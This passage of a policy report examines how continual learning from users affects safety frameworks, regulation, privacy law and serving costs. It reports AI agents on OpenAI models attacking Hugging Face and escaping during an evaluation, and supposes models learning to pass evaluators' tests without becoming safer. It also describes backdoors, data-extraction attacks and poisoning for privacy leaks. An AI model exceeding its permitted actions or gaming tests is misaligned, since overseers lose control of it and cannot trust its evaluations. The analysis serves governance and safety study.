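| California's SB 53 | A new model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one | The developer decides which checkpoint counts |

None of these texts requires a full assessment of every update. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability. According to a footnote, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its "High" danger level, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. But the framework also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning. Turning on live learning looks similar, so it would probably trigger one assessment at the start.

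The rule for later updates is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to know whether it has brought an unexpected increase in capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for "light touch" evaluations at moments such as the release of an updated model, but the company says only that it "may" run them from time to time. The framework also sets a high threshold for harm, giving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident as examples. A model could become much more willing to write ordinary malware without coming near that threshold.

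Anthropic's reports cover all the models it has released to the public as of a certain date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model updated every five hours could be 144 checkpoints further on by publication. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification, so it could treat hundreds of checkpoints as one model if it had reason to think they behaved alike. That would be reasonable for small updates, but live learning makes it uncertain whether the checkpoints do behave alike.

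In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and after every sixfold increase in effective computing power. The three-month rule would trigger tests even for a model that changes slowly, but a model updated on Cursor's schedule would pass through about 430 checkpoints between tests.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the only ones in the table written to cover live learning. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in its technical documentation. A bank could therefore let a credit-scoring system learn within limits it had set out beforehand, but learning outside those limits would need a new assessment if it affected compliance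 with the Act or changed the system's purpose. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into its later training. General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT mostly fall under other provisions, including those the code of practice explains.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. OpenAI's document under this law doesn't specify a measurable amount of change that would count, so a developer could release a long series of small updates without any one of them qualifying.

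Both SB 53 and the AI Act determine which models to regulate partly by the computing power used to train them. Wilf-Townsend argues that this measure would become less reliable if models gained abilities while in use. In his view, live learning could also weaken the main alternative, regulating how companies behave while they develop models, because important changes would come after development.

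OpenAI's practice has since become stricter than its written framework. In July 2026, agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training and was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI cuts its frontier models off from the live internet because it is less certain then that they will behave well.

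Live learning fits badly with this process. A model that learns from ChatGPT's users would be in the first and third stages at once, and users' requests would regularly take it onto the internet. Cursor's method of releasing frozen checkpoints would partly solve this, but if OpenAI applied its process to every checkpoint, it would need almost five safety reviews a day. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements already slow its releases. This is the clearest sign in the companies' documents that safety testing hinders live learning, though OpenAI introduced the requirements after its agents escaped and does not present them as a reason for avoiding live learning.

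### Ways to keep a test valid

The Initiative proposes that regulators require a changing model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that passed its tests, with a new assessment if it strays too far. One way to build such a limit into training appears in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning. It also notes that repeating the whole of safety training for every small correction is impractical. Its formula for the quantity that training should reduce is:

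L = L_pref(θ) + λR(π_θ, π_<t) − γM

L_pref measures how badly the model with weights θ satisfies people's current preferences. R measures how far its behaviour, π_θ, has moved from that of earlier approved versions, π_<t, and λ sets how heavily to penalise the movement. M is an optional term for reusing old preference data. A high λ keeps the model close to its tested behaviour but leaves little room to learn, while a low λ lets it learn more but move further from that behaviour.

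The penalty discourages drift but does not rule it out, so a developer would still need to check how far the model had moved, and the result depends heavily on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests when testers approve it, and each update lowers that number by half a refusal on average. Chance alone moves the score by about three in either direction, so comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would miss the decline. After a month, or 144 updates, the model would refuse about 918 requests, and harmful answers would have risen from 10 to 82. If the developer instead compared each checkpoint with the approved version and set a floor of 980 refusals, the model would reach the floor after about 20 updates, or four days.

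Restoring the approved version once refusals fell to the floor would not remove the cause, because they would start to weaken again if the developer kept training on the same kind of feedback. The developer would have to change the reward signal, as Cursor did when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits. A limit on average behaviour can also miss a change confined to rare inputs, including a backdoor. Limiting how far the weights move would not be enough either, because a small movement in the wrong direction can undo safety training.

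Logging a model's updates would make incidents easier to investigate, because a developer could see which conversations went into each update and which version answered a particular user. But the logs wouldn't show what the model learned from those conversations. The developer would also have to keep people's chats, or at least detailed records of them, for as long as investigators might want them.

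Another proposal is to keep the model's safety behaviour in stable parts, separate from the parts that learn. But researchers don't know how to confine safety training to one part of a model. Freezing most of the model isn't enough either, as Feng and colleagues' experiments with adapters showed, because its answers depend on the fixed and changing parts together. A more practical approach is to run a separate safety classifier that never learns from users, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3. The classifier can block dangerous answers even if the main model's refusals weaken, but only the kinds it was trained to recognise.

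The last of the Initiative's proposals, continuous testing that lets regulators see how a model is behaving at any time, has the most obvious drawback, which is the computing power it needs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring of training runs at roughly 20%. Monitoring training differs from testing a released model, but the figure gives a sense of how much computing power constant checking can take. If every user had a separately trained model, there would be as many models to test as users, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each of them could raise real privacy concerns.

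Tests could also become training data. A model that learns from its conversations may learn to pass evaluators' tests without becoming safer. This risk is smaller for internal tests, because a developer can leave its own test conversations out of the training data. When outsiders test a product through ordinary accounts, the model may learn from their questions. If they identify themselves to avoid this, the developer could give them a different version from the one the public uses.

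A developer could run quick automatic tests on every checkpoint and a full assessment every few months. The quick tests would catch a sudden fall in refusals, and the full assessment would look for subtler problems that take experts weeks to find. But outsiders would learn little about the model in use unless the developer froze a checkpoint and released it only after the results came in, which is periodic retraining again. Otherwise, only the quick tests would cover whatever the model had learned since the last full assessment.

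Looking inside the model might eventually shorten that wait. The Initiative suggests that if researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a developer could check that they still worked after every batch of updates. This would be faster than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model isn't changing, and the Initiative describes tracking features as a model learns as a research gap. Feng and colleagues also tried to detect unsafe learning by inspecting adapters, but failed.

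## Privacy and data-protection duties

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to tell her employer that she has bipolar disorder, and the developer trains its model on the conversation. She later asks the developer to delete everything it holds about her. The developer can delete the chat from its records, but it has no reliable way to remove the chat's effect on the model's weights.

Developers already train models on chats under European law, which gives people a right to erasure. Some people conclude from this right that privacy law rules out live learning, but they would need to explain what legal obstacle continuous updating adds.

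### Why weights are harder to erase than records

A developer can delete a user's chat from a database without changing anyone else's entries. Removing the chat's effect from a trained model is harder, because training spreads the effect of each example over billions of weights, and every later update starts from weights that the example has already changed.

Subtracting a user's update from a model may not erase that user's effect correctly, because later updates can change that effect. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway towards a number that a user supplies. Anna supplies 8, which moves the weight to 4. Ben then supplies 2, which moves it to 3. If Anna asks for erasure, subtracting the 4 that her update added leaves −1. But without Anna, Ben's number would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. His update had already halved her effect to 2, so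 subtracting 4 removes too much.

The developer can find the correct weight by going back to its value before Anna's update and repeating every later update without her data. If Cursor received a deletion request a month after the chat, it would have to redo about 144 updates. It would also lack the right data, because no users would have reacted to the rebuilt versions.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a form of retraining that takes less computation. The developer splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a user's data from one of 20 groups, the developer retrains only that group's model. But each model then learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models because they owe much of their ability to the scale of their training.

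Periodic retraining can erase chats slowly with little extra work. If the developer builds each version from a stored dataset, it can drop a chat from the dataset, and the next version won't be trained on it. Anthropic's promise to leave people's chats out of future training runs works this way, although older versions keep the influence until the company retires them. Under live learning, the developer updates the previous version each time, so a chat's influence carries forward indefinitely unless the developer returns to a version from before the chat. The influence may fade, as some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did, but the developer can't tell someone who complains when it will be gone.

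### What models memorise and how well they forget

Attackers can sometimes get a model to repeat its training data word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including real people's contact details. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got 77% of the first Harry Potter novel out of Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass its safeguards.

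Famous novels appear online in many copies, though, and models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears only once in their training data. So these results are weak evidence that a model would repeat one private chat. The risk would rise if a developer trained repeatedly on a small batch of recent conversations.

Machine unlearning means training a model to forget. A typical method makes the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models treated this way kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to save memory, a routine step in running a model, the figure rose to 83%, because the unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of it.

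In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which were not included in the retraining. This is a particular problem for live learning, because training on related conversations could bring back information that a developer had made the model forget.

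But the same study suggests that facts a model learned in its original training are harder to remove than facts it learned in later fine-tuning. Facts learned from a recent chat would be of the second kind, so unlearning may work better on them than these figures suggest. A developer can always retrain a model without the data, so Aubakirova and Bornstein go too far in calling unlearning impossible on the grounds that training has no operation for subtraction. Still, companies have no cheap method they could rely on to answer a legal request.

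### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It does not apply to a trained model that holds no such information, though it still applies to the chats used in training. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, to clarify when the regulation applies to a model.

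In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because information can remain "absorbed" in their weights. A developer that claims anonymity has to show that two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set
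- that ordinary questions would produce such data, even by accident

Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, based on the developer's evidence, which can include tests of how well the model resists attacks. According to the European Data Protection Board, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If personal data remains in the model, the breach may make later use unlawful too. Regulators can choose a proportionate remedy, up to ordering the developer to erase the model.

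Evidence that a model is anonymous applies to a particular set of weights, so, like a safety test, it goes out of date when the weights change. A developer that had shown one checkpoint to be anonymous would have to show this again after training on another day's chats, or explain why the new chats made no difference.

The developer is also badly placed to make the claim. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of data that may be anonymous for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A company that holds the original chats could recognise a fragment that would mean nothing to an outside firm running the same model.

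### The duties that come with training on chats

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. For training on consumer chats, the realistic ones are consent and legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, the company has to identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not override it. The European Data Protection Board mentions developing a conversational agent as an interest that can pass the first of these three steps.

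The second step looks hardest for live learning, because the company has to show that no less intrusive method would work. A memory note can record that a customer writes in Python without changing any weights. If the company wants to improve the model for everyone, it would have to explain why it couldn't take the time to filter the chats first. At the third step, regulators consider people's reasonable expectations, which depend partly on what the company told them.

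The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats a model's development and its deployment as separate phases. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* notes that regulators are supposed to distinguish the risks to people whose data was used to develop a model from the risks to people whose data it processes in use. When a deployed model learns from its users, these are the same people and the two phases overlap.

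Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. If it tells users from the start that it trains on their chats, training is one of those purposes. Chats collected before it told them are a bigger problem, and the EDPB's opinion leaves regulators to assess whether training is compatible with the original purpose. How soon the company trains on the chats makes little difference to this duty.

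The GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items when it collects them, it may not process any of the data if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Chats contain a great deal of sensitive material. Users can consent to the use of their own sensitive data, but not on behalf of other people they mention, such as a sister with depression.

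Regulators have shown some flexibility over sensitive data that companies scrape from the web by accident. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, borrow a rule that the Court developed for search engines. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the rule applies only when the processing resembles a search engine's and the developer did not mean to collect sensitive data. The developer must also filter the data before collecting it, promptly delete any sensitive data it finds and monitor the model's outputs.

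A chatbot that invites people to describe their problems would struggle to meet those conditions. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) doubts that the comparison with search engines works even for scraped data, because a search engine can remove a result for one person, while a developer can only filter what its model says.

**Erasure and objection.** People can ask a company to delete their data, and can object to its use when the company relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The company normally has a month to respond. If someone withdraws consent, earlier processing remains lawful, so the company is not automatically obliged to undo its training. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model. Periodic retraining already has this problem, and companies still do it.

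### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would add an Article 88c to the GDPR on using legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data for AI. Member states moved the provision to a non-binding recital in May 2026, then restored it to the main text in September as Article 88 bis. On 21 October they agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification.

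None of this is law yet. Member states have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which has not adopted a position. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

People disagree sharply about how much Article 88 bis would change. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the campaign group led by the privacy activist Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data lawful if AI were involved. That seems overstated. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* reports that, under the text, developing AI is not a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would still have to explain why it needed the data. European Law Blog argues more narrowly that lawmakers would prejudge part of a test that companies are supposed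 to pass case by case. It analyses a draft from 2 October, shortly before the final vote.

The Council's text gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, whereas the Council refers to the existing one, which a company can sometimes override. However, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the current definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it.

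The Council's position on sensitive data matters most for live learning. It would allow developers to process sensitive material left over in their datasets, with safeguards. But the recital explaining this exception excludes data "directly acquired by or provided to" an AI system during its deployment. The exclusion appears to cover what people type into a chatbot, and it would apply however long the developer waited before training on it.

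Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a similar exclusion for prompts in the May draft. Under that draft, a developer that could not erase sensitive data without re-engineering its model could leave the data there if it protected the data against further use. So the drafters recognised that erasing data from weights may be impractical, but they did not extend the concession to chats.

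### What regulators have done

In December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it using about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages, which around 600,000 people had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. Users noticed what looked like real names and addresses in Luda's replies, and Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot within weeks.

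In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, roughly $90,000. It found that the company had referred only vaguely to developing new services, without telling people that their messages would be used to build its chatbot, Luda, and had not removed names, phone numbers and addresses before training. Scatter Lab released a new version of Luda in 2022. In 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to compensate some of the people who had sued.

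Like Xiaoice, Luda chose its replies from a store of real messages, so much of what leaked probably came from a database the company could delete. The case is therefore better evidence about consent and careless data handling than about personal data stored in model weights. It also did not involve live learning, because Scatter Lab collected the messages before releasing Luda.

Italy's data-protection regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return a month later, after OpenAI had given people more information and a way to object to training on their data. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and reportedly annulled it in March 2026. The best-known European action against a chatbot developer has therefore given other companies little settled law to rely on.

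In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adults in the EU. It accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training, but it ruled in urgent proceedings, which are less thorough than a full trial.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than either regulator by ordering companies to destroy models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete customers' photos and the algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required similar deletion after the company had used face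 recognition on shoppers.

These orders concerned fairly small systems that the companies could survive losing. Nobody knows whether the FTC would order a frontier developer to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If it did, live learning would make the order harder to limit, because every checkpoint after the unlawful data arrived would be partly trained on that data. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would also discard what the model had since learned from people who had freely agreed to let it use their data.

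The FTC also warned companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow training on data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. Turning on live learning for existing customers without clearly telling them would fall under that warning.

### What the companies do with chats

The terms that four large developers published in 2025 show how much training on consumer chats they already consider lawful.

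| Company | Consumer chats | How to stop training | How long it keeps them | Business data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used by default | Change a setting, though rating an answer may still share the whole chat | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Used if a setting, initially on, stays on | Change the setting | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Excluded |
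| Google (Gemini) | Used while the activity setting is on | Turn the setting off or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default, up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Excluded for paid services, but not for free use of the developer interface |
| Meta | Used by default | Objection form in the EU, no general opt-out in the US | No fixed limit | Excluded from training in its 2025 developer service |

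AI developers exclude business data from training for commercial and legal reasons. A law firm won't paste a client's contract into a tool that might repeat it to a rival. Under the GDPR, a company that hires an AI provider usually remains responsible for the data, and the provider may process it only on the company's instructions. A provider that used the data to train a shared model for its own benefit would exceed those instructions and need its own legal basis.

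This makes it hard to blame privacy law alone for frozen models. The companies train slowly even on the large supply of consumer chats they believe they may use. But live learning from business customers, whose agents do much of the work that models could learn the most from, would require new contracts.

### What continuous updating adds

Frequent training leaves less time to remove personal data before a model learns from it. With monthly retraining, a user who regrets Monday's conversation can switch off training on Wednesday, and the company can still exclude the chat. On a five-hour cycle, the model has usually been trained on the chat by then. Software can strip out phone numbers in seconds, so the short cycle matters less for obvious identifiers than for what automatic filters miss, such as a story whose details point to one person in a small town.

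Frequent updates can also help someone work out what a model has just learned. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2020) showed that comparing a model before and after an update can reveal detailed information about the new data. Suppose a model gives a sentence about a named patient a probability of one in a billion in the morning and one in a million in the afternoon. The sentence is still very unlikely to appear in a reply, but the thousandfold increase suggests that somebody typed something like it that day. With yearly releases, the same comparison would combine the effects of a huge amount of data. The experiments used much smaller models than today's, and an attacker would need access to the model's probabilities, which many products don't reveal.

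An attacker could also plant training examples that make a model reveal other people's private data, as in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. Periodic retraining is vulnerable to the same attack, but live learning would let the attacker see within hours whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one.

The privacy risk also depends on how the model learns. A system that learns to imitate users' messages trains directly on their words. Cursor's method instead rewards or penalises the model's own output, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use people's replies only to score the model's answers. These two methods should be less likely to make a model repeat a user's message, but the model's answers often quote users, and neither team reports testing for leaks.

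Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. The developer limits how much any one person's data can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. For any possible outcome of training, the guarantee is:

P(outcome with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without your data) + δ

In differential privacy, a small ε means that an observer can learn very little about whether your data was included, and δ is a tiny allowance for that guarantee to fail. At ε = 0.1, including your data can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. But the privacy loss adds up over repeated updates. If each day's updates have ε = 0.1 and you chat every day, the simplest calculation gives ε = 3 after 30 days, which raises the factor to about 20. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but the total still grows as long as the system keeps learning from the same people.

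The noise that differential privacy adds during training also makes models worse. Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Still, Google has used the technique for years to train its phone keyboard's word predictions on what people type. Privacy law has not prevented that kind of learning, but a keyboard model is small and does a simple task.

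### Adapters that the provider can delete

Per-user adapters address the erasure problem better than any other available approach. If the woman with bipolar disorder had taught only her own adapter, the company could delete it along with her chats, and nothing she typed would remain in the shared model. In Bourtoule and colleagues' method, her adapter would be a group of one, so nothing would need retraining after the deletion. Other users couldn't extract her secrets from the adapter because it would never run for them.

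An adapter trained on a user's private chats would almost certainly count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board gives a similar example of a model that can't be anonymous, one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person. The company would therefore have to protect the adapter, and probably account for it when the user asked what data the company held about her. Companies already do both for stored chats.

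Adapters also make the legal basis easier to defend, because the person who supplies the data benefits and can reasonably be asked for explicit consent. The information about her sister's depression would still be a problem, although far fewer people could ever see it. A business customer could instruct the provider to train an adapter only for its own use, which fits the provider's role much better than training a shared model. If 500 employees shared that adapter, one employee's erasure request would mean retraining it without her data, but that is a far smaller job than retraining the common model.

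Per-user adapters solve the problem of erasure only while the developer keeps them separate. A developer that merged thousands of them into its common model, or trained its next model on their outputs, would face the problem again. A developer that keeps them separate gives up the benefits of a shared update and must pay to store and run an adapter for each user.

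## The cost of serving a different model to each user

Developers can afford to answer hundreds of millions of people partly because those people share one set of weights. If live learning gave every user a different set, much of the saving from sharing could disappear. How much depends on whether the provider changes all the weights for each user or only a small added set, and on how many people with different versions use the same machine at once.

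### Why sharing one copy is cheap

Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. To produce a token, a GPU typically has to read every weight from its memory. The online guide *Batching* explains that this reading takes the same time whether the GPU is serving one conversation or 32. Providers therefore use batching, which means grouping requests from different people and generating the next token for all of them together.

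Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards on the interview, gives the time for one step as the larger of two quantities:

- compute time = B × weights in use ÷ multiplications per second
- memory time = (size of the weights + B × size of one conversation's cache) ÷ memory speed

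B is the number of conversations in the batch. The cache stores the results of processing a conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess it for every new token.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, fills 140 GB. If the GPUs holding it can read 7 terabytes a second and do 700 trillion multiplications a second, reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, but the multiplications for one conversation take only 0.1 milliseconds. With a single user, the GPUs' arithmetic units are therefore idle for almost all of each step. With 32 users, a step still takes about 20 milliseconds but produces 32 tokens instead of one. If the caches took no time to read, the cost per token would keep falling until the batch held about 200 conversations.

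Batching 32 conversations increases throughput less than 32-fold because each conversation has its own cache. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured a step at 11 milliseconds for one short conversation and 13 for a batch of 32, so the GPU produced 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer conversations, the step time rose from 17 to 34 milliseconds, and the gain was 16-fold.

A separate full copy for each user ends this sharing, because reading Anna's weights doesn't help serve Ben. The copies would also sit idle most of the time. At 20 milliseconds a token, someone who receives 10,000 tokens a day would use their copy for 200 seconds, or about 0.2% of the day. Even much less idle time is expensive. *A Concurrency-Aware Methodology for LLM Infrastructure Cost Estimation* (2026) cites an industry observation that running a GPU at 10% of its load raises the cost per million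 tokens from $13 to $130.

A provider could load each copy only when its user sends a message. But moving a 140 GB copy over a single connection at 32 GB a second takes more than four seconds, and the copy would then run without batching.

### A small added part for each user

The usual form of per-user adapter avoids most of this by leaving the common weights alone. Researchers call it low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. If x is the input, the adapted model computes:

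x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

The GPU can compute the first term, xW, for everyone in the batch together, and only the much smaller second term differs between users.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers, each with four 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of about 67 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that A and B are 16 numbers across on their thin side, needs 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights for each of the model's matrices. Across all 320 matrices, that comes to about 84 million weights, or 168 MB, roughly 0.12% of the model's size.

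*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total storage for N users as the size of one shared model plus N times the size of an adapter. For a service with 1.2 billion users, that is about 200 petabytes (200 million GB). Storing a full copy of the model for each user would take 168 exabytes, more than 800 times as much.

If storage cost two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the adapters would cost about a third of a cent per user each month, and a full copy of the model would cost only $2.80. Running the copy on a GPU is the expensive part, so disk space isn't the main obstacle to per-user learning.

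These figures underestimate the size of a useful adapter. The example covers only the four square matrices that handle attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. Adapters learn more when they also cover a model's other large matrices, but that would make the adapter in the example nearly three times as large. Some customers also want higher ranks. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts typical adapters at about 1% of the model's size, which for a large model comes to 2 GB each, or a terabyte for 500.

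### Loading, training and rereading

A provider would also have to move adapters around, train them and deal with out-of-date caches.

Chen and colleagues needed about 2 milliseconds to copy an adapter from a server's main memory to its GPU, too short a delay for a user to notice. But a server with 670 GB of main memory, the largest amount in one well-known set of tests, could hold only about 4,000 adapters of 168 MB. With 1.2 billion users, most adapters would be on disks elsewhere. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average in a commercial image-generation service. That delay is tolerable when an image takes 24 seconds to make, but less so in a chat, where the user expects the first word almost immediately. The provider could shorten the wait by starting to load the adapter when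 the user opens the app.

Learning from users adds the cost of training to the cost of running the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that fully fine-tuning a model usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it, whereas training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, adapter training uses about 67% as much computation as full training. Even with adapters, a system that trained on every message would do far more computation than one that only replied.

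Training programs also keep running averages of the recent changes to each weight, which they use to choose the next change. At the usual precision, two averages for each of the adapter's 84 million weights take up 671 MB, four times as much as the adapter itself. If the provider kept them between sessions, the total for 1.2 billion users would rise from 200 petabytes to about one exabyte. Storing all of it would still cost less than two cents per user a month at the price assumed above. A provider could also discard the averages, which would make training somewhat less stable.

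When an update changes a model's weights, the cached results of the conversation no longer match the model. Suppose a user is 20,000 tokens into a conversation and sends a 100-token message. A frozen model processes only the 100 new tokens. A model that has updated itself since the last message would have to process all 20,100 or continue with a cache produced by its old weights. Separate adapters for each user also prevent providers from caching a common system prompt once and reusing it for everybody, because each adapter would produce a different cache from the same text. A shared update also invalidates the caches, but updating every five hours does this far less often than updating after every message.

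### How well systems serve many adapters

A small adapter adds a negligible number of multiplications, but serving a batch of users with different adapters is inefficient because it requires hundreds of small operations, and GPUs work best on a few large ones.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) showed that one GPU can serve thousands of adapters, the small sets of weights that customize a shared model, with little loss of speed. The system kept all the adapters in main memory and copied to the GPU only those that the current batch of requests needed. While one batch ran, it fetched the adapters for the requests waiting to run next. On one GPU with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, it handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5%. Throughput stopped falling at about 100 adapters, because the GPU can fit only a limited number of requests at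 once and only the adapters for those requests slow it down.

Sheng and colleagues also tried merging each adapter into its own complete copy of the model. With five copies on the same GPU, throughput was 2.04 requests a second, about a quarter of what the shared design achieved, and with 100 copies the GPU ran out of memory. Merging gave higher throughput when there was only one adapter, because the model then had no extra term to compute.

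*Punica*, developed at the same time, achieved 12 times the throughput of leading systems not designed for many adapters, and added 2 milliseconds of delay per token. A year later, *Compress then Serve* (2024) shrank adapters by storing their shared parts only once, and served more than a thousand at 75% of the throughput of a single adapter.

These results are encouraging, but they partly reflect how requests were distributed. In Sheng and colleagues' synthetic tests, a few adapters were much more popular than the rest, and their trace of real traffic included only about 26 adapters. When a company offers one adapter for customer service and another for translation, many requests in a batch use the same one, but if every user had a personal adapter, almost every request would need a different one.

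The most recent measurements come closer to that case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, in a version released in September 2026. They kept the batch at 256 requests and changed only the number of different adapters in use:

| Model | Time per step, 8 adapters | Time per step, 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
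| Mistral-7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms |

Each user of the Llama model would get about 46 tokens a second in the first case and 20 in the second. A batch of requests from 256 people, each with a personal adapter, would need 256 adapters, twice the largest number tested.

Much of the slowdown came from wasted GPU work. For each adapter, vLLM reserved enough work for the whole batch, even if only two requests used that adapter. Li and colleagues resized the work to fit, which alone raised throughput 2.3 times on the Llama model and 2.4 times on Mistral. They also switched a user's adapter off partway through an answer and finished it with the common model. Together the changes raised throughput by up to three times and lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average.

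Switching the adapter off partway through an answer looks less suitable for personal adapters. On one database-query task, switching it off after two steps gave worse results than switching it off before the first, apparently because the shared model was poor at continuing text the adapter had begun. A user who had taught an adapter to avoid a certain phrase might also see that phrase later in a long answer, once the adapter was off. Switching the adapter off while the model read the prompt was much worse than doing so during the answer, so providers can't easily use that method to share one cached system prompt across users.

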